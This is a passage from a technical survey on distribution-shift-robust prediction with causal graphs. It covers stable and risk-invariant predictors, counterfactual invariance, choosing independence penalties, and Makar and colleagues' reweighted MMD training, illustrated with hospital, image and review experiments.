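Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria give an algorithm that searches for a better predictor. It deletes the mechanisms that can change, tries every subset of the remaining features, and checks whether the resulting prediction can be computed from source data despite hidden confounders. It returns the candidate with the lowest loss on held-out source data, and fails only if no stable estimator of this kind exists. In their simulations of the aspirin graph, ordinary regression predicted better than this method when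 the prescribing policy was close to those in the training environments, but its error grew quickly as the policy moved away from them.

A selection node allows a variable's whole mechanism to vary across distributions. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2022) instead marks individual arrows in the causal graph as unstable. An expert can then specify that hospitals differ in how strongly sepsis prompts a blood test, while the effect of age on testing stays the same. A prediction is stable if the label's own mechanism is stable and no path that carries information between the features and the label contains an unstable arrow.

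They sort the ways of disabling an unstable arrow into a hierarchy. In their example, a label Y has a cause B and two effects, X and Z. X also affects Z, a hidden confounder links X and Y, and the arrow from Y to X is unstable.

| Operation | What it removes | Stable prediction in the example | What it needs besides the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on fewer features | Every path from X and Z to the label | P(Y \| B) | Only source data |
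| Intervention | All arrows into X, including the stable link through the confounder | P(Y \| B, Z, do(X)) | A formula that computes it from source data, which hidden confounders can rule out |
| Counterfactual | Only the unstable arrow | Y given B, Z and the value X would have had if Y were 0 | Usually the form of the equations, for example that they are linear |

Intervention can produce every stable prediction that conditioning can, and counterfactuals can produce every one that intervention can. Moving down the table preserves more information but requires more knowledge, and in general no experiment can fully check a counterfactual.

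### When a stable prediction has the smallest worst-case risk

Keeping more stable information doesn't guarantee the smallest worst-case risk. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria study classification with a bounded loss, where only one variable's mechanism can change. The hardest member of the family, Q*, is the one where the lowest risk any predictor could achieve is highest. The best predictor for Q* has the smallest worst-case risk over the whole family. The intervention predictor is the best one for a different member, in which the changeable variable is uniformly distributed whatever values its causes take. It is therefore guaranteed to be optimal only if it is also the best predictor for Q*.

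They show with an example that the intervention predictor and the optimal predictor can differ. The label Y is a fair coin, and the link between Y and a binary feature W can change. A second feature Z is always 1 when W differs from Y, and is 1 half the time when they agree. The loss is the squared error of the predicted probability (the Brier score). When Z = 0, W must equal Y, so the predictors differ only when Z = 1. In that case, the intervention predictor gives a probability of 0.33 that W equals Y, and the optimal predictor gives 0.41. The intervention predictor's risk varies from 0.11 to 0.22 across the family, while the optimal predictor's risk is 0.17 on every member. So a stable conditional distribution doesn't always give a constant risk. The next section covers the conditions under which it does.

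Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria show that, for regression with squared loss, the intervention predictor is optimal if it either reduces to an ordinary conditional distribution given some of the features or doesn't depend on the values of the changeable variables. The aspirin graph meets neither condition, because the effect of chest pain on the prediction depends on whether the patient takes aspirin.

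A test on hospital records suggests that the difference between the intervention model and the worst-case optimum can be small in practice. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria predicted sepsis in 278,947 emergency visits from vital signs, demographics and a lactate test, which doctors had not ordered in most visits. They reweighted the evaluation records to imitate hospitals with other ordering policies, and compared three models. The conditioning model left out the lactate results and whether a test had been ordered. The intervention model used all the features but weighted each training record by the inverse probability of the ordering decision. They trained the counterfactual model against the worst ordering policy.

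All three beat an unadjusted model when the link between sepsis and testing fell far enough below its training value. The counterfactual model had the lowest worst-case Brier score, slightly below the intervention model's. The intervention model's score improved further when sick patients were tested more often. Under log loss, which is unbounded, the counterfactual model did worse than the intervention model. The simulated shifts followed the assumed graph, so the experiment compares the methods under a correct graph but can't show that the graph fits real hospitals.

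### Shifts of a stated size

Letting a mechanism change arbitrarily can add absurd distributions to the target family. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, consider a laboratory test that doctors order more often for sick patients. If the ordering policy can change in any way, the worst case for their predictor is a hospital that tests all healthy patients and no sick ones.

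They therefore describe the change by a few parameters and bound them. With O = 1 for an ordered test, A for age and Y = 1 for disease, the new policy is

log-odds of O = 1: η(A, Y) + δ₀(1 − Y) + δ₁Y.

Here η is the log-odds of testing in the source distribution, δ₀ changes how often healthy patients are tested, and δ₁ changes how often sick patients are tested. The expert has to name the variables that influence the ordering decision and say how large the δ's can be. The δ's are easier to judge when converted to testing rates. In one simulation, doctors test 27% of healthy and 73% of sick patients. Adding 2 to both log-odds raises the rates to 73% and 95%, and subtracting 2 lowers them to 5% and 27%.

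In the two-feature example, the reliable rule overtakes the shortcut rule at p = 0.8, where the log-odds of agreement have fallen by 0.81.

Thams and colleagues evaluate an existing predictor and don't train a new one. The loss under a given shift is a reweighted average over source data, but large weights make this estimate noisy and finding the worst δ is hard. For small shifts they use the approximation

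E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E[ℓ] + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g and H contain the first and second derivatives of the expected loss at δ = 0. Both can be estimated from source data. If testing changes by the same log-odds for everyone, g is the average covariance between the loss and the ordering decision among patients with the same age and disease status. The worst δ of limited length is then quick to compute.

They tried this on a gender classifier for synthetic faces, with 31 parameters for the relations among attributes such as age, baldness and lipstick. Shifts of length 2 lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average, and shifts of length 8 lowered it by 23 points. They examined one shift of length 2 closely, and it lowered accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same length. Among other changes, this shift raised the share of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9%.

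Thams and colleagues warn that the computed worst case is too optimistic if the expert overlooks an important shift. Like group DRO, the method also doesn't immediately cover changes in what faces look like given their attributes.

### Transformations that leave the label unchanged

An expert may be unable to say which pixels make up a cow's outline but still know that a new background doesn't turn the cow into a camel. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, use this kind of knowledge. They assume that

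Y = m(g(X), η),

where g(X) is the part of the input that determines the label and η is noise independent of g(X). The target family keeps g, m and the distribution of η fixed and lets everything else about X change. A causal invariant transformation is any change T to the input for which g(T(x)) = g(x).

Wang and colleagues prove that, among the predictors whose output stays the same under all these transformations, the one with the lowest risk on the source distribution also has the smallest worst-case risk over the family. The expert therefore doesn't need to know g. A subset of the transformations is enough if applying them repeatedly can turn any input into any other with the same g. For instance, rotation by one degree can replace all rotations by whole degrees. In the two-feature example, the transformation flips the shortcut, so a rule that gives the same answer after the flip can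 use only the reliable feature.

Their training method adds a penalty for the largest difference between the predictor's output on an input and its outputs on transformed versions of that input. One experiment used digits whose colors matched their class in training but were random in the test, and the transformation replaced each colored digit with its uncolored original. The method reached 96.9% accuracy, while the best of six other methods reached 28.1%. The other methods had the same images but no penalty that tied each colored digit to its original, so the comparison mainly shows the value of pairing the images.

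A second test used photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Nobody could write down the transformation between these styles, so Wang and colleagues trained an image generator to convert pictures from one training style to another. ERM was 79.3% accurate on sketches, which were left out of training. Adding the generated images to ERM's training data raised its accuracy to 80.5%, and the penalty method reached 84.7%.

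The expert must be right that the transformation preserves the label. Wang and colleagues give the example of rotating handwritten digits, but a 180-degree rotation turns a 6 into a 9.

### When the graph is wrong

If the developer wrongly holds a factor fixed, the predictor is not protected against shifts in that factor. In the aspirin example, a developer who believes that all hospitals prescribe alike will train the ordinary predictor in the first hospital and get 0.54 for a patient in the third, where the right figure is 0.30. If the developer wrongly lets the factor vary, the predictor discards useful information and gives 0.40 in hospitals where 0.54 is right. This loss of accuracy shows up in held-out source data, whereas the harm from a wrongly fixed factor may appear only after deployment.

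An arrow drawn backwards can cause either error. Conditioning on Z blocks the path between X and Y if X affects Z and Z affects Y, but opens it if X and Y both affect Z. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria point out that reversing one arrow can therefore make a stable prediction unstable.

*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the effect of balancing training data depends on the causal graph. Balancing makes the label and the shortcut independent in the training data, and the paper tests it on tasks with different graphs. In the digit tasks, the model predicts whether a number is small or large, and the shortcut is a band of colored noise. The table gives percentage accuracy.

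| Task | On the balanced training distribution | With no shortcut association | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, image graph correct | 87.1 | 88.0 | 83.6 |
| Digits, with a second shortcut that nobody balanced | 76.9 | 64.7 | 55.5 |
| Digits, noise color depends on label and shortcut together | 90.3 | 67.2 | 0.0 |
| Product reviews, where the text affects the label | 57.4 | 58.3 | 39.9 |

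The second shortcut is a factor wrongly held fixed. In the third task, the color carries information about both the label and the shortcut, so no part of it is specific to the label. On the reviews, the fully balanced model's accuracy stayed steady, but Schrouff and colleagues argue that balancing reduced performance, because a model balanced only by label reached 65.8% on its own training distribution. Without the shortcut association, that model scored 55.8%, less than the fully balanced model, so the experiment only weakly supports their argument.

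The right training penalty also depends on why the label and the shortcut are associated. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) assumes that the useful features cause the label. If a hidden confounder links the label and the shortcut, the useful features are independent of the shortcut. If the label causes the shortcut, the useful features are independent of the shortcut only among cases with the same label. A penalty based on the wrong independence makes the predictor rely less on the useful features.

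Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence condition is right for every graph. On digits with a color shortcut, the condition derived from the graph gave 70.4% accuracy, compared with 29.4% to 50.0% for ERM and methods with a fixed condition. Part of this gap may arise because the graph-derived condition uses color labels, while the fixed conditions use the environment. The association between label and shortcut can be checked in the data, but if the useful features also vary with the environment, an expert has to explain why.

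Few studies deliberately vary the errors in a graph, and their results differ. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) estimates how image corruptions affect a classifier's accuracy, and finds that a misspecified graph adds less than one percentage point of error on average. *Use What You Know* (2026) studies models that draw causal conclusions from data and a partial graph. It finds that their performance falls quickly as more arrows point the wrong way, but only gradually as more are marked "unknown". Neither paper measures the worst-case risk of a predictor built from a wrong graph.

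The bike-rental experiment by Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria is closer to practice, because nobody knows the true graph. They assumed that the mechanisms behind humidity, temperature and wind change with the seasons, and predicted rentals in a season left out of training. Their estimator had the lowest error of four methods in three of eight tests. But in the season where ordinary regression had its highest squared error, 47.7, their estimator's error was 54.8. Anchor regression, which guards against shifts of limited size, matched or beat ordinary regression in all eight tests.

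A developer who is unsure of the graph can use independence tests to narrow it down to a set of graphs that fit the data equally well. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria describe two ways to continue. The developer can build a stable predictor for each graph, but choosing among them requires data from a new environment. Or the developer can look for a prediction that is stable under every graph in the set, which guards against picking the wrong one. Such a prediction may not exist, though, and the developer must still specify which mechanisms can change.

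## When the best predictor for one distribution is the best for the whole family

Once an expert has drawn a causal graph and marked the mechanisms that can change, the developer still has to find a predictor for the whole family of distributions, which is usually infinite. Under some conditions, the developer can do this by solving an ordinary prediction problem on one member of the family. Makar and colleagues prove this for the image graph, in which the label Y (the animal) and the shortcut V (the background) both affect the image X.

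### Risk-invariant predictors

A predictor is risk-invariant if it has the same risk on every member of the target family 𝒫. The set of such predictors is

F = { f : R(f; P) = R(f; P′) for all P and P′ in 𝒫 }.

An optimal risk-invariant predictor has the lowest risk of any predictor in this set. We can compare their risks on any distribution in 𝒫, since each predictor's risk is the same on all of them.

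Constant risk is of little use by itself. A program that labels every animal a cow has the same risk on every distribution with the same share of cows.

The family keeps P(X | Y, V) fixed, so a predictor's risk within each combination of label and shortcut, written r(y, v), is fixed too. Its overall risk on a target is

R(f; P_t) = Σ_y P(y) Σ_v P_t(v | y) r(y, v).

Since P_t(v | y) can be any conditional distribution, the sum stays constant exactly when, for each label, r(y, v) is the same for every v. A risk-invariant classifier therefore errs as often on cows in a pasture as on cows on sand, although it may err more often on cows than on camels. Four of the 16 rules in the two-feature example meet this condition: following the reliable feature (risk 0.20), guessing its opposite (0.80), and the two constant guesses (0.50 each).

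Makar and colleagues' proof uses three claims that come with the image graph: some function e recovers X*, the part of the image that the label affects, from every image (X* = e(X)); the label and the shortcut don't cause each other; and the label frequencies are fixed. Makar and colleagues also assume that every combination of label and shortcut has positive probability in the source distribution. The proof doesn't use this assumption, but the developer needs it for estimation from source data. For example, if the source has no images of cows on sand, the data contain no information on how a predictor performs on such images.

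### The unconfounded distribution

In the unconfounded distribution P°, a member of the family, the shortcut V is as frequent as in the source distribution S but is independent of the label Y, so P°(V | Y) = S(V). In the two-feature example, P° is the distribution with p = 0.5. Makar and colleagues prove that the Bayes predictor for P°, which has the lowest possible risk on P°, depends on the input only through X* and is an optimal risk-invariant predictor for the whole family.

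Step 1: the Bayes predictor for P° uses only X*. For an input x with x* = e(x), the graph gives

P°(x | y) = P(x* | y) · Σ_v P(x | x*, v) P°(v).

The sum doesn't involve y, so it cancels when Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for the label:

P°(y | x) = P(y) P(x* | y) / Σ_y′ P(y′) P(x* | y′).

On the source distribution, the sum contains S(v | y) instead of P°(v), so it varies with y and doesn't cancel. An ordinary predictor therefore depends on the shortcut. In the two-feature example, when the reliable feature is positive and the shortcut is negative, the label is positive with probability 0.80 at p = 0.5 but 0.31 at p = 0.9.

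Step 2: any function of X* has constant risk. Its risk on a member of the family is

R(f; P) = Σ_y P(y) E[ℓ(f(X*), y) | Y = y].

The expectation depends only on P(X* | Y), which is the same on every member, and so is P(Y).

Step 3 is to show that the Bayes predictor for P° is the best of the risk-invariant predictors. No predictor has a lower risk on P°. Each risk-invariant predictor has the same risk on every member of the family, so the ranking of these predictors on P° holds on every member.

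Makar and colleagues use the logistic loss, but the steps hold for other losses, because the best prediction at x depends only on P°(Y | x).

The proof takes X* as given. Data on features and label alone can't reveal which part of the input is X*. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) proves this with two target families that share a training distribution, and the same construction works here. In the two-feature example, both families contain the training distribution. In one, the feature that is right 80% of the time keeps its link to the label while the link of the 90% feature can change, and in the other the roles are reversed. Following the 80% feature is the only one of the 16 rules that beats random guessing on every member of the first family, but it is always wrong on some members of the second.

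### From constant risk to the smallest worst-case risk

Makar and colleagues' result compares the Bayes predictor for P°, written f°, only with other risk-invariant predictors. A short derivation extends the comparison to every predictor g:

W(g; 𝒫) ≥ R(g; P°) ≥ R(f°; P°) = W(f°; 𝒫).

The worst-case risk of any predictor g is at least its risk on P°, because P° belongs to the family. That risk is at least the risk of f° on P°, because f° is the best predictor there. The risk of f° on P° is its worst-case risk, because f° has the same risk on every distribution in the family. So no predictor has a smaller worst-case risk than f°.

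The derivation requires only that the predictor have the same risk on every distribution in the family and be optimal for one of them. That distribution is then at least as hard to predict as any other in the family, like Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria's Q*.

### Where the argument fails

If p stays between 0.85 and 0.95, the family excludes P°, where the shortcut rule has a risk of 0.50. The shortcut rule then has lower risk than the reliable rule, an optimal risk-invariant predictor, on every member of the family.

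How close the family must come to P° depends on the loss. Under zero-one loss, any p between 0.2 and 0.8 can replace P° in the derivation, because following the reliable feature is also the best rule there. The family must come closer to P° when the task is to predict probabilities. If p ranges from 0.7 to 0.95, the predictor that uses only the reliable feature, giving probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, has a Brier score of 0.160 throughout. The best predictor for p = 0.7 uses both features, and its worst score over this range is 0.143.

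Step 2 of the proof fails when label frequencies change. If a predictor uses only X* and errs on 30% of positive cases and 10% of negative ones, its risk is 0.20 when the two classes are equally common, 0.28 when 90% of cases are positive, and 0.12 when 10% are. The best predictor can also change. In the two-feature example, always guessing +1 has a risk of 0.10 when 90% of labels are positive, half that of the reliable rule. The guarantee still holds for the reliable rule in this example because it errs on 20% of each class. Its risk is therefore 0.20 at any label frequencies, and it is optimal when the classes are equally common, so the derivation above still applies.

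The assumption that X* can be recovered from the input is harder to check than the other assumptions. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, study the same kind of family without it, and show that the best predictor for P° can then fail elsewhere. Their example has a numerical label Y with variance 1 and two features that mix label and shortcut:

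V = aY + noise, X₁ = Y − V + noise, X₂ = Y + V + noise.

The noise variances are 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and a changes across the family. When a = 0, the label and the shortcut are independent, and the best predictor is 0.26X₁ + 0.43X₂. Its two weights differ, so part of V remains in the prediction.

| Predictor | Squared error at a = 0 | At a = −1 | At a = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best predictor for a = 0 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 1.21 |
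| (X₁ + X₂)/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Always guess the mean | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding the two features cancels V, so the second predictor has a constant risk of 0.33. It isn't the best predictor at a = 0, but the other predictor's risk grows without limit.

Puli and colleagues therefore look for a representation r(X) of the input such that, under P°, the label Y is independent of the shortcut V given r(X). The P° predictor based on such a representation does at least as well in log-likelihood on every member of the family as a predictor that ignores the input. If one of these representations makes all the others redundant, it is the best of them on every member. To get the smallest worst-case risk among all predictors, Puli and colleagues add two conditions: the full input must itself be such a representation, and the family must include sufficiently diverse relations between the label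 and the shortcut.

A predictor of this kind needn't have constant risk, although constant risk is a convenient way to reach the smallest worst-case risk. Suppose the shortcut is fog, the labels are balanced, and the reliable feature is right 95% of the time in clear weather but 65% in fog. A predictor that follows the reliable feature has a risk of 0.05 on a target without fog and 0.35 on one where every picture is foggy. It still has the smallest worst-case risk, because no predictor does better when every picture is foggy.

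### Counterfactual invariance

Risk invariance concerns averages. A stricter requirement is that changing the shortcut should not change the prediction for any single case. Developers often test language models this way, for example by replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" in a film review and checking that the predicted star rating stays the same. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn the test into a definition. Let X(v) be the input that would have occurred if the shortcut had been v and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor is counterfactually invariant if

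f(X(v)) = f(X(v′)) for all v and v′, with probability 1.

The tasks studied are of two kinds. In the first, the label affects the features. A reviewer's star rating influences the text of a film review, and the shortcut is the film's genre. In the second, the features affect the label. Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading it, and the shortcut is the review's sentiment.

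In both tasks, the label and the shortcut can become associated through confounding or selection. The type of product can be a hidden confounder, since book reviewers may be more upbeat than clothing reviewers, and readers of book reviews may also be more generous with helpful votes. Selection occurs when the label and the shortcut both influence which cases enter the data. For example, if a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, horror will look like a sign of quality.

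X_free is the part of the input that the shortcut doesn't affect. Veitch and colleagues call the association between the shortcut and the label purely spurious if the rest of the input gives no further information about the label once X_free and the shortcut are known.

Here the confounding or selection can differ between source and target, but the causal relationships and label frequencies stay fixed. If the label affects the features, then under squared loss or cross-entropy, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest source risk also has the lowest target risk among counterfactually invariant predictors. As in the proof above, this holds because P(X_free | Y) and P(Y) don't change, so P(Y | X_free) doesn't either.

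If the features affect the label, the same holds when the association is purely spurious and comes from selection alone. If it comes from confounding alone, Veitch and colleagues also require X_free and the confounder to contribute additively to the label. Otherwise the confounder could make the relationship between the text and the votes differ across targets.

These results compare counterfactually invariant predictors only with one another. To show that the best of them has the smallest worst-case risk among all predictors, Veitch and colleagues must assume, in both kinds of task, that the association is purely spurious and that every value of the shortcut occurs with more than one label. Under these assumptions, a predictor that gains from the shortcut on one target loses on another where the association is reversed. Makar and colleagues likewise say that their results extend to other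 graphs if the association is purely spurious.

Without pure spuriousness, counterfactual invariance can discard information that is useful on every target. Enthusiastic reviewers may write in more detail, and readers may find detail helpful. A predictor that is counterfactually invariant to sentiment can't use the amount of detail, because sentiment affects it. In the extreme case where sentiment alone determines detail and detail alone determines helpfulness votes, guessing from detail is always right, but a counterfactually invariant predictor must make the same guess for every review.

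### Which independence to test for

Nobody observes the same review with two different sentiments, so ordinary data can't show directly whether a predictor is counterfactually invariant. Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that such data can test:

| Causal direction | Source of the association | Every counterfactually invariant prediction is |
|---|---|---|
| Label affects features | Confounding or selection | Independent of the shortcut given the label |
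| Features affect label | Confounding only | Independent of the shortcut |
| Features affect label | Selection only, purely spurious | Independent of the shortcut given the label |

The two independences usually conflict. If most cows stand on grass, an accurate predictor will predict "cow" more often on grass, so one that predicts it equally often on every background must be less accurate. They don't conflict in P° because the label and shortcut are independent there. Makar and colleagues therefore reweight the source data to imitate P° before penalizing dependence on the shortcut.

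Veitch and colleagues tested the choice between conditional and unconditional penalties by fine-tuning BERT on Amazon reviews. In one experiment, they attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the", with the choice of suffix associated with the review's score. Because the score affects the text, the prediction should be independent of the suffix given the score. A penalty for violating this condition reduced the share of predictions that flipped with the suffix to 1.4%. With the unconditional penalty, the share fell no lower than 2.8%, and accuracy dropped. In a second experiment, the label was the product category and the shortcut was sentiment. The unconditional penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped sentiment words than no penalty did.

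Even the right independence doesn't guarantee counterfactual invariance. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of independences limits how often changing the shortcut changes the prediction. Their simplest example amounts to a prediction that equals the shortcut when a hidden fair coin lands heads and the shortcut's opposite when it lands tails. This prediction is statistically independent of the shortcut, but changing the shortcut while the coin stays the same always changes the prediction.

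If the family keeps P(X | Y, V) fixed, a prediction that is independent of the shortcut given the label has the same distribution in every group with that label. Its group risks r(y, v) are then equal across v, so its overall risk is constant even if individual predictions flip when the shortcut changes. This independence can be tested, and it is sufficient for a developer who only needs constant risk, but not when individual predictions matter, for example when the "shortcut" is a person's sex and the aim is to treat the person the same way as if their sex had been different.

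Fawkes and Evans also prove that in almost all models with discrete variables, a counterfactually invariant function can use only features that the shortcut doesn't affect. If the shortcut affects every feature, only constant functions remain. This casts doubt on the assumption that X* can be recovered from an image, since a background may affect every pixel. However, "almost all" means that exceptions have probability zero when the model's probabilities are drawn at random. Images aren't produced that way, so they may be an exception. The theorem also rules out only exact invariance, so a predictor could still be nearly invariant.

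### No fixed independence condition suits every shift

Many training methods each enforce one independence condition on every dataset. Kaur and colleagues prove that no such condition is always right by distinguishing four ways another attribute, such as lighting or location, can relate to a label that the useful features cause. The table shows which conditions the useful features satisfy when their own distribution is the same in every environment.

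| Relation between attribute and label | Features independent of the attribute | Features independent of the attribute given the label |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Yes | Yes |
| Label causes attribute | No | Yes |
| Hidden confounder | Yes | No |
| Selection | No | Yes |

Neither column has "yes" in every row. If the distribution of the useful features differs between environments, both conditions can fail, and the developer has to test them within each environment. Even then, no single condition is universal, because the second and third rows require different ones.

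Kaur and colleagues conclude that for any fixed condition there is a dataset on which a method that enforces it won't yield a risk-invariant predictor. Their proof relies on a theorem that a risk-invariant predictor must satisfy every independence that the useful features satisfy. The theorem as stated is slightly too strong, because constant risk only requires the average loss in each group to match, and two groups can have the same average loss with different distributions of predictions. But the table doesn't depend on that theorem, and it alone shows that any fixed condition will sometimes penalize a predictor for using the right features.

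They measured the harm using photographs of toys in five categories, where the category determined the lighting in most training images. Each environment also contained different toys, so the useful features differed between environments. The correct condition was therefore independence given both the category and the environment.

| Independence condition on features and lighting | Accuracy on the unseen environment |
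|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 65.5% |
| Unconditional | 72.7% |
| Given the environment | 76.2% |
| Given the category | 79.7% |
| Given both | 85.4% |

Even the wrong conditions beat ERM here, but Kaur and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using validation data from the test distribution, which a developer without target data can't do. When the researchers increased the weight on the condition given only the environment, accuracy fell below 40%, whereas it hardly changed with the correct condition.

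The result also applies to fewer cases than summaries usually suggest. In a supplement, Kaur and colleagues repeat the analysis for tasks in which the label causes the useful features, as in the image graph. In these tasks, independence given the label holds for all four relations if the features have the same distribution in every environment. Otherwise, it holds within each environment. A developer who knows that the label causes the features doesn't have to find out why the shortcut is associated with the label. Choosing the condition is hard when the features cause the label or when the direction of causation is uncertain.

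## Estimating a risk-invariant predictor from data with shortcut labels

Under the image graph, the best predictor for the unconfounded distribution P° is an optimal risk-invariant predictor, but developers rarely have data from P°. Their data come from a source distribution in which, say, most cows stand on grass. To address this, Makar and colleagues use auxiliary labels that record the shortcut V (here the background) for every training image. They weight the images to imitate P° and penalize the network if its internal representation of an image depends on the background. The finished predictor needs only the image, not a background label.

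### Weighting the training data

A training case with label y and shortcut v gets the weight

u(y, v) = P(y) P(v) / P(y, v),

where all three probabilities come from the source distribution. The numerator is how common the combination would be if label and shortcut were independent, and the denominator is how common it is in the data. In the two-feature example, each combination would have a share of 0.25 under independence. The two combinations in which label and shortcut agree have a share of 0.45 each, so their weight is 0.56. The two in which they disagree have a share of 0.05 each, so their weight is 5.

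| Which features agree with Y | Share in training | Weight | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Shortcut only | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Reliable feature only | 0.08 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.02 | 5 | 0.10 |

The shortcut rule is wrong in the last two rows, so its weighted risk is 0.50, up from 0.10. The reliable rule is wrong in the second and fourth rows, and its weighted risk stays at 0.20. Training on the weighted data therefore selects the reliable rule.

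This works because the risk within each combination, r(y, v), is the same under the source distribution and P°. The expected weighted loss is therefore Σ P(y) P(v) r(y, v), which is the risk under P°. With unlimited data, weighting alone would be enough.

With limited data, the estimate depends heavily on a few cases. For the reliable rule, an estimate from 10,000 weighted examples at p = 0.9 is about as noisy as one from 3,600 examples drawn from P°. At p = 0.99, the largest weight is 50, and the estimate is about as noisy as one from only 400 examples from P°. Makar and colleagues add the penalty mainly to reduce this variance.

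### The discrepancy penalty

The network can be written as f(x) = h(φ(x)), where φ turns the image into a representation (a list of numbers) and h turns the representation into a prediction. Under P°, the best predictor uses only the part of the image that the label affects, and that part is independent of the background. A good representation should therefore have the same distribution on both backgrounds.

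Makar and colleagues measure departures from this with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For two distributions P and Q and a set Ω of functions, it is

MMD(P, Q) = sup of E_P[ω] − E_Q[ω] over all ω in Ω.

If some function in Ω has a much higher average on one background than on the other, the MMD is large. They choose an Ω for which the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, and for which nobody has to search over functions. The squared MMD can be computed from a similarity score k(φᵢ, φⱼ), which is 1 for identical representations and falls toward 0 as they move apart:

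MMD² = average k within V = 0 + average k within V = 1 − 2 × average k between the two.

The training objective combines the two parts:

minimize over h and φ: Σ uᵢ ℓ(h(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + α · MMD²(φ given V = 0, φ given V = 1).

The weights also enter the averages in the MMD, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Without the weights, the penalty would penalize the right predictor. In the unweighted two-feature data, the reliable feature is positive in 74% of cases with a positive shortcut and 26% of cases with a negative one, because both features are correlated with the label. Only four of the 16 rules make predictions independent of the shortcut in these data, and all four have a risk of 0.50. After weighting, the reliable feature is positive half the time at either shortcut value, so the penalty for the reliable rule is zero.

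### Two-step cross-validation

The developer still has to choose α and the bandwidth γ, which sets how fast the similarity score falls with distance. Choosing the most accurate model on held-out source data would favor models that use the shortcut. The MMD on the training data is also a poor guide, since a network can overfit the penalty and reach a low value there that doesn't carry over to new images. Makar and colleagues therefore select in two steps:

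1. Compute the weighted MMD on each of five validation folds and use a t-test to check whether its mean differs from zero. Discard every model with a p-value below 0.05.
2. Among the remaining models, choose the one with the best weighted validation performance.

The t-test is a rough filter. The estimated discrepancy is never negative, so even a perfectly invariant model has an average slightly above zero. On the other hand, a model whose discrepancy varies a lot between folds can pass despite depending on the shortcut.

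### The structural gap and the learning gap

What the developer sees in training is the weighted average loss R̂ᵘ(f), and what matters is the risk on a target P_t. Makar and colleagues split the difference in two:

R(f; P_t) − R̂ᵘ(f) = [R(f; P_t) − R(f; P°)] + [R(f; P°) − R̂ᵘ(f)].

The first bracket is the structural gap, which remains even with unlimited data if the predictor depends on the shortcut. The second is the learning gap, which comes from the finite sample.

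For the structural gap they prove that if the MMD under P° is at most τ, then

R(f; P_t) ≤ R(f; P°) + 2τ

for every target in the family. To see where the 2τ comes from, write the gap as

Σ_y β_y · P(y) · [r(y, 0) − r(y, 1)], with β_y = P_t(V = 0 | y) − P°(V = 0).

Each β_y lies between −1 and 1, so if the MMD keeps |P(y)[r(y, 0) − r(y, 1)]| below τ for both labels, the sum can't exceed 2τ.

But the MMD only constrains averages of functions of the representation, while the loss also depends on the true label. The theorem therefore assumes that the label can be computed exactly from the representation. The loss on positive cases is then a function of the representation alone, and the MMD limits how much its average differs between backgrounds if Ω contains that function.

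Without this condition the bound can fail. In the fog example from the previous section, the reliable feature is right in 95% of clear pictures and 65% of foggy ones. With balanced labels, the feature is positive half the time in both clear and foggy pictures, so the MMD is zero and the bound implies no gap in risk. If half the pictures under P° are foggy, the risk there is 0.20, but it rises to 0.35 on a target where every picture is foggy. Most real tasks have some label noise and can satisfy the condition only approximately.

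The result on the learning gap covers linear models, f(x) = σ(wᵀx), where σ is the logistic function. Let Δ be the difference between the average input at V = 0 and at V = 1 under P°. An MMD of at most τ limits the part of w that points along Δ to a length of τ/‖Δ‖. This shrinks the class of candidate predictors, and a smaller class has less room to fit noise. The standard measure of that room is the Rademacher complexity, which is the average correlation that the best-fitting member of the class achieves with random ±1 labels. If w has length at most A, and inputs extend at most B_V along Δ and B_R in the other directions, the upper bounds on it are

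- A √(B_R² + B_V²) / √n with the limit on the length of w alone, and
- (A · B_R + τ B_V/‖Δ‖) / √n with the MMD limit as well.

For A = 1, B_R = 3 and B_V = 4, the first bound is 5/√n, and the second falls to 3/√n as τ goes to 0. The gain is largest when the shortcut dominates the input, such as when the background fills most of a photograph. These are upper bounds, so a smaller one suggests better learning from limited data but doesn't prove it.

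The optimal risk-invariant predictor has an MMD of zero under P°, so a stronger MMD penalty doesn't exclude it, although stronger regularization usually excludes some good predictors. Makar and colleagues show that this advantage disappears when a developer applies the penalty to unweighted data from another distribution. The optimal predictor has a positive MMD on that data, and any limit below that value excludes it.

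Weighting loosens the theoretical bound on the learning gap, because the bound grows with the largest weight and the average squared weight. In the two-feature example at p = 0.9, these are 5 and 2.8. The bound also assumes that the weights are known exactly.

### Birds and chest X-rays

Makar and colleagues reported two sets of experiments in 2022. In the first, they trained a ResNet-50 network on images of gulls and warblers pasted onto water or land backgrounds, with bird and background matching in 90% of the images. They tested it at other match rates and repeated this in 20 simulations. They measured AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The weighted penalty did better than standard training, weighting alone and random image augmentation, especially when the test match rate was far from 90%.

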